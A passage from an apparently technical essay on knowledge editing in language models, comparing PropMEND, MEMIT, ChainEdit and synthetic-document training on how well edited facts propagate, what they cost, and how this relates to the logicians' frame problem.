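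If a network had learned a general way to make a fact usable, its score should depend little on whether a question is about currency or some other relation. The prompt column shows how small the difference between relations can be. PropMEND seems to have learned mostly which consequences to prepare for, much as a designer's dependency list would specify them, though some of what it learned carries over to other relations. In a version that edits fewer layers, replacing the training questions about consequences with paraphrases lowered the familiar score from 56.7 to 10.6 per cent, close to the unedited model's score. PropMEND's performance therefore depends mostly on the choice of training questions, and people still designed the stories and selected the relations.

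The stories also leave out half of the original difficulty, which is removing outdated beliefs. The model has none about Adam Jacobson because he is invented, but an edit about Messi would still have to remove the model's belief about his old league.

PropMEND is quick once trained. Editing and testing 50 examples took 102 seconds longer than running the unedited model, compared with 1,059 seconds for MEMIT. However, PropMEND needed about 10 gigabytes of extra memory. Accuracy on simple questions about the real entities was mostly preserved, falling from 91.1 to 85.8 per cent in the hardest setting. Liu and colleagues tested only single edits and short answers, and found in preliminary work that longer answers tended to get worse.

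### Is this listing effects by hand again?

Logicians gave up on lists of effects partly because n lamps on a shared switch needed 2^(n+1) action laws. Training on consequences arguably brings these lists back, but a model now writes them.

That reply answers the argument from numbers, for a reason that has little to do with language models. Those laws had to cover every combination of switches in advance, whereas a list written at the time of an edit has to cover only the current situation. Closing the shared switch changes at most n lamps, and the list for Messi's move has to include only the league of the club he joined, not the leagues of every club he might have joined.

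Dong and colleagues' results also support the reply. On questions whose connecting facts the model knew, adding the rules raised MEMIT-Merge's logical generalization on Llama-3-8B from 19.5 to 71.0 per cent. Much of the edit's failure arose because nothing applied the rule at the right moment, which an automatic procedure can do. Selecting the rules by hand after the model had filtered them changed the scores by only a few points in either direction.

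The objection still applies in a different form, because every list of consequences is finite. ChainEdit's list ends with the consequences its rules produce, deductive closure training's ends after one layer, and the synthetic documents' ends when the money runs out. None of these stopping points depends on whether an important consequence is still missing. Varied documents may lessen the problem if training on some consequences carries over to others, and the bakery budgets suggest that it does. But 40,000 documents about baking probably mention much of what the tests cover, so it is unclear how much the model inferred for itself.

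A generated list also goes out of date when Messi next changes clubs, like any stored list of consequences. The outdated league may be especially hard to remove in this case, because the model has learned it from thousands of documents. A record of which fact each consequence came from would show what to retrain, but the model would still have to be retrained.

Training on varied documents looks like the best of these methods for a few plausible and lasting facts, because its effects spread furthest and hold up best when challenged. It is poorly suited to keeping up with player transfers. At 10,000 documents per player, generating the text for a thousand transfers would cost between $4,000 and $20,000 before any training, and each new transfer window would require more documents. Stating the new fact in the prompt costs almost nothing and handled unfamiliar relations better than PropMEND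 did, but a persistent user can more easily persuade the model to abandon a fact supplied this way.
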